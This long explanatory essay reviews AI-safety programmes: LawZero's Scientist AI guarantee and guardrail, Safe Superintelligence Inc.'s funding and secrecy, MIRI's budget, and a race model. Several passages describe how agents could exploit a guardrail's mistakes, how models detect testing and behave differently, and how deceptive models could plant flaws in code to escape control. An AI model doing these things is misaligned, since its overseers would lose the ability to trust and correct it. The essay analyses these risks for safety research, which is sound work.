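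Formally, the theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite and that training cannot reach predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. The hard questions are how large the two numbers are. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training provides no signal that favours dangerous predictors. They also assume a neutral prior and neutral data, since somebody could choose the records so that even honest answers led people towards harm. They concede that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Scientist AI is therefore not yet provably safe, if that means having a stated limit on a stated harm.

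A simpler result covers the ideal case. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach P_n, so the system is safe if P_n is safe behind the guardrail. The theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that real training produces along the way.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck, and asked what evil could come from such a network. This makes the condition sound easier to meet than it is, because a random network is harmless mostly through incompetence. R_shell has to be small in every band, including those with very low loss, where a random network would be an excellent predictor by chance. Such networks are so rare that nobody could collect a sample and count the dangerous ones. The paper states this stronger requirement but supports it with a geometric argument rather than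 measurements.

### Twenty mistakes at once

The main reason to expect R_shell to be small is that some harms require many mistakes that fit together. Consider a plan with 20 steps, each of which the guardrail must wrongly judge safe. If each mistake has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, the chance of all 20 is

0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

Bengio and colleagues use a larger example, in which a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 people over 100 critical turns each. If the error rate is 1% per turn and errors are independent, the probability of an error on all 10,000 turns is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this calculation a heuristic and say that the theorem does not assume independence.

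Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network because it uses the same weights to answer every question. One misconception, for example that anything phrased as vaccine research is harmless, could let all 20 steps through, even if the predictor has no hidden plan and no memory of the earlier questions. If one predictor in 1,000 has that misconception, the chance of all 20 mistakes is at least 10⁻³, which is 10¹⁷ times the figure for independent errors. If the mistakes always occur together, the chance is 0.1, the same as for a single mistake.

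Bengio and colleagues' best reply is that a broad misconception would make many other answers wrong too, which would raise the loss. They require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, which should expose a predictor that misunderstands toxins in general. A mistake that affected only 20 answers among billions would barely change the loss, but they argue that such patterns of error are extremely rare among all the ways of being slightly wrong.

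To illustrate the geometry, suppose a predictor gives 10,000 answers, 20 of which matter for the harm. If the overall error points in a random direction, those 20 answers account for 0.2% of the squared error on average, and the chance that they account for 10% or more is below 10⁻²⁰⁹. But this assumes that all directions are equally likely, which largely brings back the assumption of independence.

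A more general version in the appendix leaves room for correlation. Within a loss band B, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most

exp(K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B).

Here d_B is the effective number of ways in which predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ_B is how much rarity each contributes. N_H(B) is the number of harmful patterns, K_B^μ allows for an uneven starting distribution, and K_B(t) allows for training that happens to favour dangerous predictors. If d_B Ψ_B is 100 and the other terms add up to 40, the bound is e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. If correlated errors reduce d_B Ψ_B to 40, the bound is 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that d_B Ψ_B can collapse when harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

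They suggest training many predictors, grouping those with similar losses and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it is small, because the search might have missed them.

### Why the guarantee requires a fresh start

LawZero's planned experiment with a partially retrained model would lose the guarantee because R_shell describes the predictors at the start of training. A random network has no coherent goals, but a model that has already learned to imitate people may well have some. Dangerous predictors might therefore be common from the start, which could make the theorem's bound useless even though the theorem would still be true.

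Bengio still wants to try retraining an existing model, and says the mathematics helps engineers see which precautions to keep when they skip others. For example, avoiding reinforcement learning costs much less than training a huge model from scratch. This is sensible engineering, but evidence that a retrained model is safe would have to come from tests, as it does for any other model.

### What the theorem leaves out

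Bengio and colleagues are clear that their safety argument covers only misalignment that arises inside the predictor. They list several things it does not establish:

- It does not rule out misuse. Someone with bad intentions could use honest predictions to do harm.
- It does not rule out honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power.
- It does not protect against hazards that the data fail to reveal. The theorem measures danger with P_n, not with the true probabilities. If nothing in the records suggests that a new compound is poisonous, even a perfect predictor could approve a recipe for it.
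- It does not supply a finished algorithm for relabelling text. The paper sets out what the relabelling must achieve, and the guarantee assumes that somebody has achieved it.
- It does not cover tampering with the data, hostile questions, groups of predictors that interact, or agents that use the predictor.

This approach also does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it has worked out internally and not just what people would say. The explainer must state its reasons in words, and the predictor must give them consistent probabilities, so a false justification should raise the loss. But the network might also contain knowledge that it cannot express in words.

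LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, likewise describes it as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of hidden goals inside the predictor, but not of misuse. An accurate answer about the toxin is more useful to a poisoner than an inaccurate one, so the system needs a guardrail.

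### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor can influence the world just by answering. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI so trusted that whichever candidate it predicts will win the election does win. Either prediction would be accurate, so the AI would need some criterion besides accuracy to choose between them.

The proposed solution is to treat publishing an answer as an action and ask the predictor what would follow from it. A forecast q is consistent if

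q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q̃ is the answer the system publishes and do(…) means that it actually publishes that value. Say that a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the system publishes 5%, because its customers stay calm, but a 90% chance if the system publishes 90%, because they rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts are consistent. The scaffold would choose between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast is consistent, it could publish the one that comes closest.

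This works well for the bank, since almost everybody would prefer 5%. In the election, whoever wrote the rule might be choosing the government. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the answer that commits to the least about the future, and the system could also decline to answer. They also say that making sure the predictor is accurate about the effects of its possible answers remains an open problem. Its accuracy will rarely be possible to check, because the system publishes only one forecast and nobody sees what effects the others would have had.

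### Turning the predictor into an agent

A predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A simple program could use it to estimate how likely each of a thousand possible actions is to achieve some goal, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. This is close to Yudkowsky's old objection to "tool" AI, that searching for the best plan is dangerous whoever carries it out. A predictor that can predict exactly what an expert chemist would do next can also do much of the chemist's work. Fornasiere and colleagues propose stopping public users from asking about the behaviour of agents. Applied strictly, that would also block many harmless questions about elections, markets and other people.

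Bengio accepts that a predictor can become an agent, and he regards this as useful. Any goals would be written in the scaffold instead of encoded in the network's weights. This is an improvement because an auditor can examine a written goal much more easily than billions of weights. But the goal could still be a bad one, or someone could replace it after the audit.

Users also want agents, and companies are unlikely to give them up for a machine that only returns probabilities. Wiblin worried that a predictor might be less intelligent because it could not learn by running experiments, or that it might know a lot but be very bad at using a web page. Bengio replied that it could learn from recordings of what other agents did and what happened next. It could also estimate which experiments scientists would learn the most from, and the guardrail could reject any harmful ones.

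LawZero therefore plans to build an agent on the predictor. For each possible action, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, such as not harming anyone. These estimates would give the agent a policy, or rule for choosing actions.

A clever policy could find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and an agent tries 5,000 harmful plans with independent results, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Bengio called a fully adversarial contest "hopeless" for the guardrail. He would avoid it by using the same network for the policy and the guardrail and training them together, so that the policy does not learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. The predictor would also estimate the reliability of each of its answers,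 and the system would reject an action when that estimate was too low.

This should help with mistakes the guardrail makes when it is uncertain. It will help less with confident mistakes, which a search for the highest-scoring plan is most likely to find. Bengio says he can reuse the mathematics behind the predictor to give the agent the same kind of guarantee. However, the 2026 paper doesn't cover agents, and LawZero describes them as current research. A proof would have to show that a network can learn to choose actions for their effects without being rewarded for those effects during training.

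### No trained Scientist AI yet

LawZero does not appear to have published any large-scale experiment on Scientist AI by December 2026. In late November, its *Research* page listed one experimental paper and no results from a trained Scientist AI of any size. On 10 November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as one that researchers were still building.

The experimental paper tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read one of several sentences, by switching some signals off or adding random noise, and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they also learned to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch signals off during training and add noise when a model is in use,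 so a model might be able to work out whether it is being trained. This is a reason to distrust tests of ordinary models, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

The assumptions about language would be among the easiest to test. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking a trained predictor about the same claim in both formats, "X is true" and "somebody said X", and checking whether its answers stay consistent when the claim is paraphrased or translated. The claim that the Earth is flat would be an easy case, because the training data include plenty of relevant measurements. A harder test would use subjects that appear in the training data almost entirely as things people said, and for which only the experimenters know the correct answers.

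## What is known about Safe Superintelligence Inc.?

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has raised far more money than any of the other main programmes, but it has published no theorem, design or results from a trained system. LawZero has published a theorem and a design, but no such results. Most of what outsiders know about SSI comes from a one-page founding statement, a long interview with Ilya Sutskever and the announcement of a deal with Nvidia.

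### Leaving OpenAI

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later helped lead its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI in line with human values. In November 2023 he and other board members removed Sam Altman as chief executive. *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sutskever first called this "the board doing its duty" and expressed regret the following week. Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, as did the team's other leader, Jan Leike, who complained that safety had taken a "backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team.

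A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. Sutskever had not publicly criticised OpenAI when Nolan wrote, but the new company looks designed to avoid the problem that Leike described. In the company's *Superintelligence is within reach*, the three founders promised "one goal and one product", which a small team in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv would build. They planned to work on safety and capability together, and wrote that keeping safety ahead would let them "scale in peace".

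Gross was the first chief executive, but he left for Meta in June 2025. Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy became president. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked why Gross would leave if SSI was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Meta had offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He had refused, but Gross "in some sense said yes" and got access to a lot of money sooner. Nobody else from SSI joined Meta.

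Gross's decision to leave is weak evidence about SSI's research, particularly since the alternative pays so well. It still carries some weight because he knew far more about the company's progress than any outsider did.

### Why more computing power may not be enough

Sutskever told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling". Companies could invest with little risk because more data and computing power reliably produced a better model. He thinks this approach is reaching its limit because the supply of text is finite. He also doubts that a hundred times more computing power would transform what models can do, though it would improve them.

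Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, which would explain why a model can win a programming contest but then introduce a new bug while fixing an old one, and bring back the old bug while fixing the new one.

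Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, because their ancestors did both for millions of years. It cannot have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Sutskever concludes that people have a better general method of learning, and that a machine could probably have one too. He adds that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy.

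Part of the method may be a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result. A chess player who loses a piece does not need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve this purpose in people. He had read about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. However, he thinks a value function would only make learning faster. He said he had opinions about the principle behind human generalisation but could not discuss them freely.

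He also predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". A year later they had not, and Levent Alpöge had used Claude to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's community certified. Sutskever could reply that mathematics suits the first student, because a model can practise endlessly and a computer can check its answers. His diagnosis could then still be right, but his prediction about current methods looks less convincing than it did in 2025.

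### A superintelligence that still has to learn

Sutskever imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which knows fairly little but learns very quickly, and which people would send out to become a programmer or a doctor. He does not expect it to be able to do every job when it is released. This continual learning differs from how most current models work, because their weights stay fixed after training.

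Patel pointed out that copies of such a model could learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The combined model might become superintelligent without redesigning itself. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, but expected competing companies to specialise in different kinds of work.

Continual learning makes a safety guarantee much harder. Suppose SSI tests a model thoroughly and then releases 10,000 copies, which learn on the job for a year in hospitals, banks and law firms. The tests covered the model as released, but the copies' weights have changed many times since. Yudkowsky worried that an AI's goals might go wrong during one of a thousand rewrites, and each period of learning is a kind of rewrite. A lasting proof would have to cover the learning method and everything the copies might encounter. Otherwise, SSI would have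 to check each new version before anyone used it, which would slow the learning that makes the system valuable. Globes reports that earlier attempts to let models learn during use could make them lose information or their safety restraints.

### Caring about sentient life

Sutskever proposed that companies try to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thinks this might be easier than building an AI that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. People seem to understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he suggests that empathy for animals comes from this. An AI might develop empathy for people in a similar way.

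The argument assumes that the AI will be sentient, which Sutskever did not try to show. It also assumes that understanding another mind leads to caring about it, although a skilled con artist can understand people well without caring about them. Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs. If there were 8 trillion AIs and 8 billion people, people would be about 0.1% of the total. An AI that cared about all sentient beings equally might reasonably decide to use the world's electricity for other AIs.

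Sutskever accepted that this might not be the best criterion and said he wanted companies to have a short list of such ideas to consider. He also warned that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even a sensible aim single-mindedly. He suggested that one solution might be to avoid building an agent that pursues reward in the usual way, and noted that people tire of one reward and move on to another.

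Sutskever's more promising idea about why alignment is difficult was that an AI's ability to learn human values and its ability to act on them are both fragile, and that this might be because AIs generalise unreliably. If so, the research that makes SSI's AI more capable would also make it safer, and it would make sense to work on both together. But an AI that generalises well from the wrong goal will pursue that goal more competently. Steinhardt made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2013, saying that an AI would learn what people want without necessarily acting on it. Sutskever said the question of how better generalisation would affect alignment was still unanswerable.

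### "Maybe"

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in the plan, but said it might have to change if the work took a long time, and he also wanted people to see powerful AI early. He forecast that an AI that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years, a long time for a company with no product to sell.

The official plan has not changed. The July 2026 announcement with Nvidia still describes SSI as a "straight-shot" lab with one product.

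Sutskever expects other companies to become much more cautious as their systems grow more powerful, and to end up with similar aims for alignment. He told Patel that SSI differs mainly in its technical approach. If he is right about the other companies, the case for SSI depends on a method it has not described.

### Three rounds and four totals

In September 2024 SSI raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In spring 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*, which cites the Financial Times for that figure. The investment firm Greenoaks led that round with $500 million.

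Nvidia invested in SSI on 27 July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) called the investment "substantial" but gave no figure. Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that put it at $5 billion. The deal also gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, which should increase SSI's computing power roughly tenfold. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that the increase should take 12 months. The announcement did not disclose how much computing power SSI already had, so outsiders cannot work out the new total.

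SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, points out that the Nvidia deal moves a prominent lab off a competitor's hardware. Globes expects Nvidia to get its money back through SSI's purchases of processors, so SSI may not be free to spend much of the investment on anything else.

The published totals conflict:

- Sutskever said in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion, which matches the first two rounds.
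- FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) adds Nvidia's reported $5 billion and arrives at about $8 billion.
- Globes gives $7 billion, even though it mentions the same $5 billion from Nvidia.
- SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives more than $7 billion and cites PitchBook, a company that tracks investments.

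According to 智东西, PitchBook's $7 billion does not include the Nvidia deal. If so, the total would be about $12 billion, and SSI would have raised about $4 billion between November 2025 and July 2026 without announcing it. The $8 billion figure seems the most reliable because every round in it has been reported. Sutskever has confirmed only the first $3 billion.

### The model that did not arrive

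In the summer of 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just received access to the most important model of the year, but did not name it. 机器之心 reports that people online connected his post to SSI, partly because of a rumour that a smaller lab had made a breakthrough in continual learning. The commentator who passed on the rumour said it was unverified.

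A day later, Globes reported Baker's claim that the launch would come by early the following week. It also reported that experts guessed the model could update its own weights while reading a document. They thought this kind of learning might be SSI's main achievement, and were not at all certain that the company had made a safer AI.

FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) found that by 26 November the company had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. Further rumours in October had not led to a release either. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will release nothing by the end of 2028. One of its pages wrongly dates the Patel interview to July 2026, which makes Sutskever's openness to an early release look more recent than it is.

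### What investors know

Investors could value SSI at $32 billion without expecting it to succeed. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion, a 3.2% chance of success would justify that valuation, ignoring the wait and any new shares issued. Investors could also profit if SSI became valuable without building a safe superintelligence. In 2025 even the investors had seen little of the company's research, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. The Decoder attributes the valuation largely to the founders' reputations.

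Nvidia's investment is better evidence, because the company invested after "obtaining rare access" to the research, and people there presumably liked something they saw. But Nvidia has published no assessment of the research, and FutureSearch rightly treats Nvidia's support as the endorsement of a commercial partner. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia had described significant research milestones, but the announcement mentions none. Sutskever says in the announcement only that SSI has research "worthy of scaling up", which suggests that the method had not yet been tested at a large scale.

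None of this helps an outsider judge SSI's promise that safety will always stay ahead of capability. They would need to know how SSI measures safety and capability, and what it would do if safety fell behind. For example, SSI could promise not to use ten times as much computing power until its current model had passed a published set of tests. The Nvidia deal was an obvious occasion for such a promise, but the announcement does not contain one.

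### Is the secrecy justified?

SSI has a stronger reason for secrecy than MIRI had. MIRI feared that its alignment work might incidentally help people build more powerful AI, whereas Sutskever's unpublished ideas are about making machines learn as well as people do. If these ideas work, publishing them would help every frontier lab build a more capable system, and nothing would make those labs adopt his views on sentient life. SSI is also small, with just over 50 staff according to Globes, which makes secrets easier to keep, though one of the people who knew its early research best now works for Meta.

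But secrecy also protects SSI's valuation, because outsiders cannot tell a method that is too powerful to publish from one that does not work. They also cannot correct mistakes in the method, and if the research fails, they may learn as little from the failure as they did from MIRI's.

SSI could also reveal more about safety without giving away how its AI learns. It could explain what it means by "ahead", describe the tests it uses, or report whether values that a model learned in one setting carried over to another, though competitors could infer from a very good result that there was something worth looking for. Sutskever himself told Patel, "You've got to be showing the thing." So far, the only outsider publicly known to have looked closely at SSI's research is Nvidia, which sells chips to SSI and owns part of it.

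## Can a small programme afford to matter?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised about $8 billion, roughly a thousand times what MIRI spent in 2020. MIRI and LawZero can't train a frontier model on their budgets, let alone a superintelligence, so they can only matter by changing what richer organisations do.

### MIRI's savings

From 2019 to 2023, MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, the most in 2020 and the least in 2022. It projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025.

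Its income has been much less regular. In 2020 Open Philanthropy granted it $7.7 million over two years. In May 2021 MIRI announced an anonymous gift of cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, its largest ever, and another worth about $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Both gifts came less than six months after MIRI said publicly that its main research had largely failed, so its donors were evidently willing to give despite poor results.

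That left MIRI with more money than it had plans for. It ran no formal fundraiser from 2020 to 2024, and it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Most of this was in stocks and bonds, which had done well. But MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund policy work, and said that it would have to scale back drastically if too few did. One reader complained that the update barely described what MIRI had done that year. A staff member replied that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal.

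### LawZero's first eighteen months

LawZero started with 15 staff and about $30 million in donations, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). That is $20 million a year, or $1.3 million per employee, so he presumably planned to hire quickly and buy a lot of computing time.

In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero would not disclose the amount but had by then raised more than $35 million, so the grant was probably not much more than $5 million. In spring 2026 Bengio still put LawZero's philanthropic funding at about $35 million.

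By July 2026 LawZero had roughly 40 staff. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told The Logic that he could see it growing to 100 within a year and eventually to well over 300 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). At $20 million a year, the $35 million LawZero had raised from donors would have run out in about March 2027. Perhaps six months before then, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (roughly US$215 million), about six times the donor total.

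### What the funders want

Money from each of these sources comes with its own expectations.

| Who pays | Examples | What they expect | How this can bend the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | MIRI; LawZero until 2026 | Progress on a cause they share | Towards whatever a few wealthy people find convincing |
| Venture investors, before there is a product | SSI | A very large return, eventually | Towards capability, which is easier to sell than safety |
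| A chip maker | SSI; LawZero, through donated computing | More demand for its chips | Towards methods that use a lot of computing |
| Customers | Frontier labs; LawZero's planned guardrail | Something useful now | Towards safeguards that rarely get in the way |
| Governments | LawZero since September 2026 | National capacity, jobs and influence | Towards local suppliers and visible national benefits |

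Donors probably leave researchers the most freedom, but even they have interests. LawZero (2025) presented the Gates grant largely as support for scientific discovery and mentioned drug discovery as a possible use. Scientific discovery fits Scientist AI well enough, but it is a different aim from preventing an AI from escaping human control, and a benchmark for one may be of little use for the other.

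A chip maker's interests are harder to reconcile with a small programme's. If LawZero found a way to train an honest model with a tenth of the usual computing power, laboratories with little money would benefit, but Nvidia might sell fewer chips. Even if Nvidia never interferes, researchers with plenty of donated computing time have less reason to look for methods that need less of it.

LawZero, a nonprofit, also hopes to sell a product. Its vice-president Catherine Saine told Patriquin that the immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models, and that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. If a bank's AI agents handle a million harmless requests a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, the bank will have 10,000 complaints a day to deal with and will ask for a looser threshold. But customers would also test the guardrail much harder than any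 donor could, and some may need one because large insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. Ramadori said LawZero would have won if everybody else's models became so safe that nobody bought its product.

In their February 2026 declaration, Canada and Germany said they aimed to strengthen "sovereign AI capacity" and depend less on foreign technology, according to the Government of Canada. When Ottawa first promised to back LawZero, before naming a sum, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada needed its own infrastructure for safety research (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). The September money will pay for an office in Berlin and for dedicated computing in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

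If computing in Canada costs 20% more than elsewhere, LawZero will get about a sixth less of it for the same money. That loss is small compared with the benefit of funding on a scale no donor had offered. A bigger risk is that a later government could pay less, because the funding is only "up to" C$300 million.

### Three thousand to one

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined capital spend of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That is about 3,000 times LawZero's funding, which comes to about US$250 million for several years of work, counting donations and the maximum government funding. It is over 100,000 times MIRI's 2025 budget.

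These ratios exaggerate the gap that matters for research, because most of the data centres will serve customers or run many experiments. The cost of training one frontier model is a better comparison. Labs rarely publish that figure, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a full-scale Scientist AI trained from scratch would cost "billions". If that means between $2 billion and $10 billion, it is 8 to 40 times LawZero's funding.

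So LawZero cannot pay for the full version, but any of the four companies could. Even $2 billion is less than 0.3% of what the four plan to spend this year. This supports Bengio's view that the labs lack attention more than money.

### Showing it small

LawZero's answer to the gap is to produce evidence that somebody else will act on. As Bengio described it, the plan has four parts:

1. Train models with fewer than about ten billion weights from scratch, and compare them with ordinary ones.
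2. Fine-tune (partially retrain) a larger open model, preferably one that has not yet been through reinforcement learning.
3. Offer the predictor to companies as a guardrail for the agents they already have.
4. Use the results to persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for the full version.

The first part is cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so training a model with ten billion weights on two trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 83,000 hours, or $250,000 at $3 an hour. Scientist AI also has to generate and assess explanations for what it reads, but even if that made training ten times more expensive, LawZero could afford dozens of attempts.

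This step succeeds only if relabelling text works in practice and makes the model measurably more honest. Small models are not very good at deception, so if the ordinary model rarely lies on purpose, the new one has little room to improve. Even a large gain might disappear in a model capable of more elaborate plans.

Fine-tuning a large model avoids the problem of size. Bengio hopes to show that deception falls as retraining continues, with no loss of capability. But he says that the most advanced models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A drop in measured deception could therefore mean that the model has become more honest or that it has become better at passing honesty tests. LawZero would need evidence to distinguish the two, and it could not rely on the theorem, which does not cover retrained models.

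The guardrail has to be clever enough to detect harmful behaviour by the agent it watches. Companies now use either small networks that look for particular harms, which a cleverer agent might fool, or full language models, which might be dishonest. Wiblin noted Anthropic's conclusion that the best monitor for its Mythos model was Mythos itself. He thought an independent judge would be useful even if it were less intelligent, since it would have less reason to hide the agent's misbehaviour. Bengio agreed, and thinks a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm.

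A successful guardrail could make the last step, replacing the agent behind it, harder. A company that has bought a guardrail can tell its customers and its regulator that it has dealt with the problem, and may see no need to spend billions on replacing the agent. Bengio himself says the guardrail isn't the full answer.

If each of the four parts had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have about a 41% chance of success (0.8⁴).

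### Arriving too late

That figure leaves out the deadline. In spring 2026 Bengio said the work needed to accelerate over "the coming year or two". If LawZero has convincing results by the end of 2027, and a company takes six months to decide and another year to train the full model, the model would be ready in the middle of 2029. By then the labs would be selling systems much more capable than the ones LawZero had tested against, and might reasonably ask for a new comparison.

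Arriving late is also dangerous because, in the meantime, the labs increasingly use AI to design the next AI. Bengio worries that a deceptive model could hide flaws in code that is too long or complicated for people to check, and that later models could use those flaws to escape control. An honest system that arrived after this had happened would first have to find the flaws.

He has two replies. The first is that LawZero aims for what he calls an "anytime answer": the early versions should be of some use even if the later ones never arrive, and a working guardrail would allow more time to develop the rest. The second is that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. This is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it isn't evidence that LawZero will be quick enough.

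### A model of the race

LawZero wants to influence the race without winning it, whereas SSI intends to build a superintelligence itself. Whether a careful team makes a race safer by joining it is a question that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman took up in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model has the following parts:

- cᵢ, the capability of team i, is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
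- sᵢ, the safety level that the team chooses, runs from 0 to 1.
- cᵢ − sᵢ is the team's progress, and the team with the most progress wins.
- The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.
- e, the enmity between teams, also runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e.

Suppose everybody knows that team A has capability 1.0 and team B has 0.8, and that e is 0.5. If both chose perfect safety, A would win and B would get 0.5. But B could drop its safety to just under 0.8, overtake A, and get nearly 0.8. A has to cut its own safety to prevent this.

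To overtake A, B always needs a safety level at least 0.2 below A's. Winning is therefore worth at most s_A − 0.2 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.5 × s_A. B has no reason to overtake as long as

s_A − 0.2 ≤ 0.5 × s_A, or s_A ≤ 0.4.

So A chooses 0.4 and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Both teams would do better under a treaty than by racing. Racing gives A 0.4 and B 0.2, but if B could commit to not overtaking, A would choose perfect safety and they would get 1 and 0.5.

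If team C enters with capability 0.9 and the same enmity, A's lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though A still wins.

If C refuses to take any risk, its progress is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, against 0.6 for A, so C loses and the risk stays at 60%. To win with perfect safety, C would need a lead of at least 0.5 over A, because if its lead were smaller, A would do better by cutting corners to overtake it. If C instead cared very little about who wins, with an enmity of 0.1, it would have no reason to overtake a safe leader. The risk would again stay at 60%, but only if A believed that C was sincere. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as careful entrants, and neither persuaded its rivals to relax.

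Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams always increase the danger when every team knows every team's capability, and when no team knows even its own. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that felt able to be careful. They also found that more information about capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. A programme that advertises its progress may therefore do harm even if it releases nothing.

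The model is crude because it assumes a single winner and teams that know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas real labs disagree about the risk by large factors. It does show that good intentions are not enough to make an entrant helpful. To help, SSI would have to be far ahead or convince its rivals that it will not race them.

### If safety were cheaper

The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, an assumption Bengio rejects. He told 80,000 Hours that companies take risks because they have no method that is both competitive and backed by strong safety guarantees, and that if they had one, they would benefit commercially from using it. Governments could also regulate more easily, because they would no longer be asking their own companies to fall behind.

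A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each unit of safety reduces progress by k units, so that progress is cᵢ − k × sᵢ. With only A and B in the race, A can sustain a safety level of 0.2/(0.5k), up to 1. This gives the original 0.4 at k = 1, 0.8 at k = 0.5, and perfect safety at k = 0.4. In this example, the new method only has to cut the progress lost per unit of safety by 60% for A to be perfectly safe.

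It matters who adopts the method first, though. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might bet on LawZero's method to leap ahead, and Bengio found this plausible. If only B gets the method, at k = 0.5, it can overtake A while giving up less safety than before. That makes overtaking more attractive, so A has to cut its safety to about 0.27 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 73%. If only A gets the method, it can choose perfect safety, because B would have to drop below 0.3 to overtake it and would rather let A win. So LawZero has a reason to offer its method to the leading lab first, or to all the labs at once, even if a struggling lab is more willing to listen.

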